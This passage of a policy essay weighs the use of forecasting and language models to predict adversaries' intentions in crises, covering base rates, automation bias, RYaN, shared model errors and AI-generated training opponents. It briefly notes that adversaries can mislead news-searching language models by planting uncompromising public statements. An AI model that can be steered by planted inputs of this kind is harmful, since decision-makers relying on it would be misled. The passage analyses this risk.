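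None of these experiments tested heads of government or predictions about what an adversary intends. In the easier rounds of the aircraft task, participants could check the advice against the shape of the wings and tail, but a president has no such way to check a forecast of another leader's decision.

More accurate models won't necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation errors when a system had been consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. So a model that had been right in 20 crises might be especially dangerous if it was wrong in the next one.

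### Adversaries who know about the model

A model's past error rates may not hold once an adversary knows what the model measures. In 1984 a senior KGB official, Lev Shapkin, told the East Germans that RYaN faced "the problem of not getting deceived," according to Schaefer and colleagues. The United States may have misled the Soviets without meaning to. The FBI noted that some US agencies had used double agents to pass along military plans, which Moscow could have read as preparations for a first strike.

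Deliberate concealment could make a model much worse at warning of attacks, and a government that judged the model by its hit rate would hardly notice. Suppose an adversary learns to hide half of the attacks that the 90% accurate model would have detected. The model now warns of only 45% of attacks. With a base rate of 2%, the chance of an attack when there is no warning rises from 0.2% to 1.2%. But the overall hit rate falls only from 90% to 89.1%, because attacks are so rare.

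An adversary that wants concessions can trigger warnings on purpose. If it knows that its rival's analysts estimate resolve from public statements, it can make more uncompromising statements. Language models that search the news can be misled the same way. Keeping a model secret makes this harder, but it also keeps outsiders from checking the model's accuracy. A leader who learns that a rival's model predicts he will back down also has a new reason to hold firm.

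Rival governments may also use similar models that make the same mistakes. Some of the models in Payne's simulated crises underestimated their opponents when a deadline was close. If advisers on both sides of a real crisis relied on such models, each government might expect the other to give way at the last moment. But a shared model could help by giving both governments the same estimate of their chances in a war, at least until each added its own secret information.

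Shared errors also make a second model less useful. If two models are each 90% accurate, as in the earlier example, and their errors are independent, a second warning raises the chance of attack from 15.5% to 62%. If the second model always repeats the first one's mistakes, the chance stays at 15.5%.

### Disputes with few precedents

The calculations above assume a known base rate. Disputes over AI itself, such as a demand that a rival stop training a powerful model or a threat to attack its data centers, have few past cases from which to estimate one. An analyst could use arms control talks, quarrels over export restrictions or attacks on nuclear facilities as comparisons, but each would give a different estimate of the risk of force.

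The choice of comparison can affect the estimated chance of attack more than the model does. If one comparison implies a base rate of 0.5% and another implies 10%, the same warning means a 4% chance of attack under the first and a 50% chance under the second. An adviser who can't justify one comparison over the other should give the leader both results.

A model's detection and false-alarm rates may not hold for a new kind of dispute. They depend on which behavior usually comes before an attack, and nobody yet knows how a government behaves before it uses force over AI.

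### The case for relying on models

Leaders who ignore a model must rely on human judgment, which also has an error rate, so a model that is often wrong may still be the better choice. The board found that the analysts who wrote the US intelligence estimates of 1984 had explained away facts that did not fit their conclusion. Human judgment also did poorly in Tetlock's research and in Green and Armstrong's tests of role thinking.

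A model with written assumptions is also easier to challenge than a leader's intuition. The KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority. Anyone in the Politburo who saw this in writing could have pointed out that the United States had not attacked the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only nuclear power. This is a reason to prefer bargaining models to language models, because nobody can list all the assumptions behind a language model's answer.

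Leaders can also respond to a model's warning in ways that do little harm if it is wrong. A 15.5% chance of attack is a good reason to collect more intelligence, to ask what else could explain the adversary's behavior, or to call the adversary's leader.

Some uses don't require accurate predictions. *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education* (Garinet and Murphy, 2026) proposes training young officers against AI-generated opponents, because human opponents take a lot of preparation and scripted ones become predictable. Such an opponent can teach officers to adapt even if no real commander would behave the same way. But the officers may later expect a real adversary to act like the simulated one.
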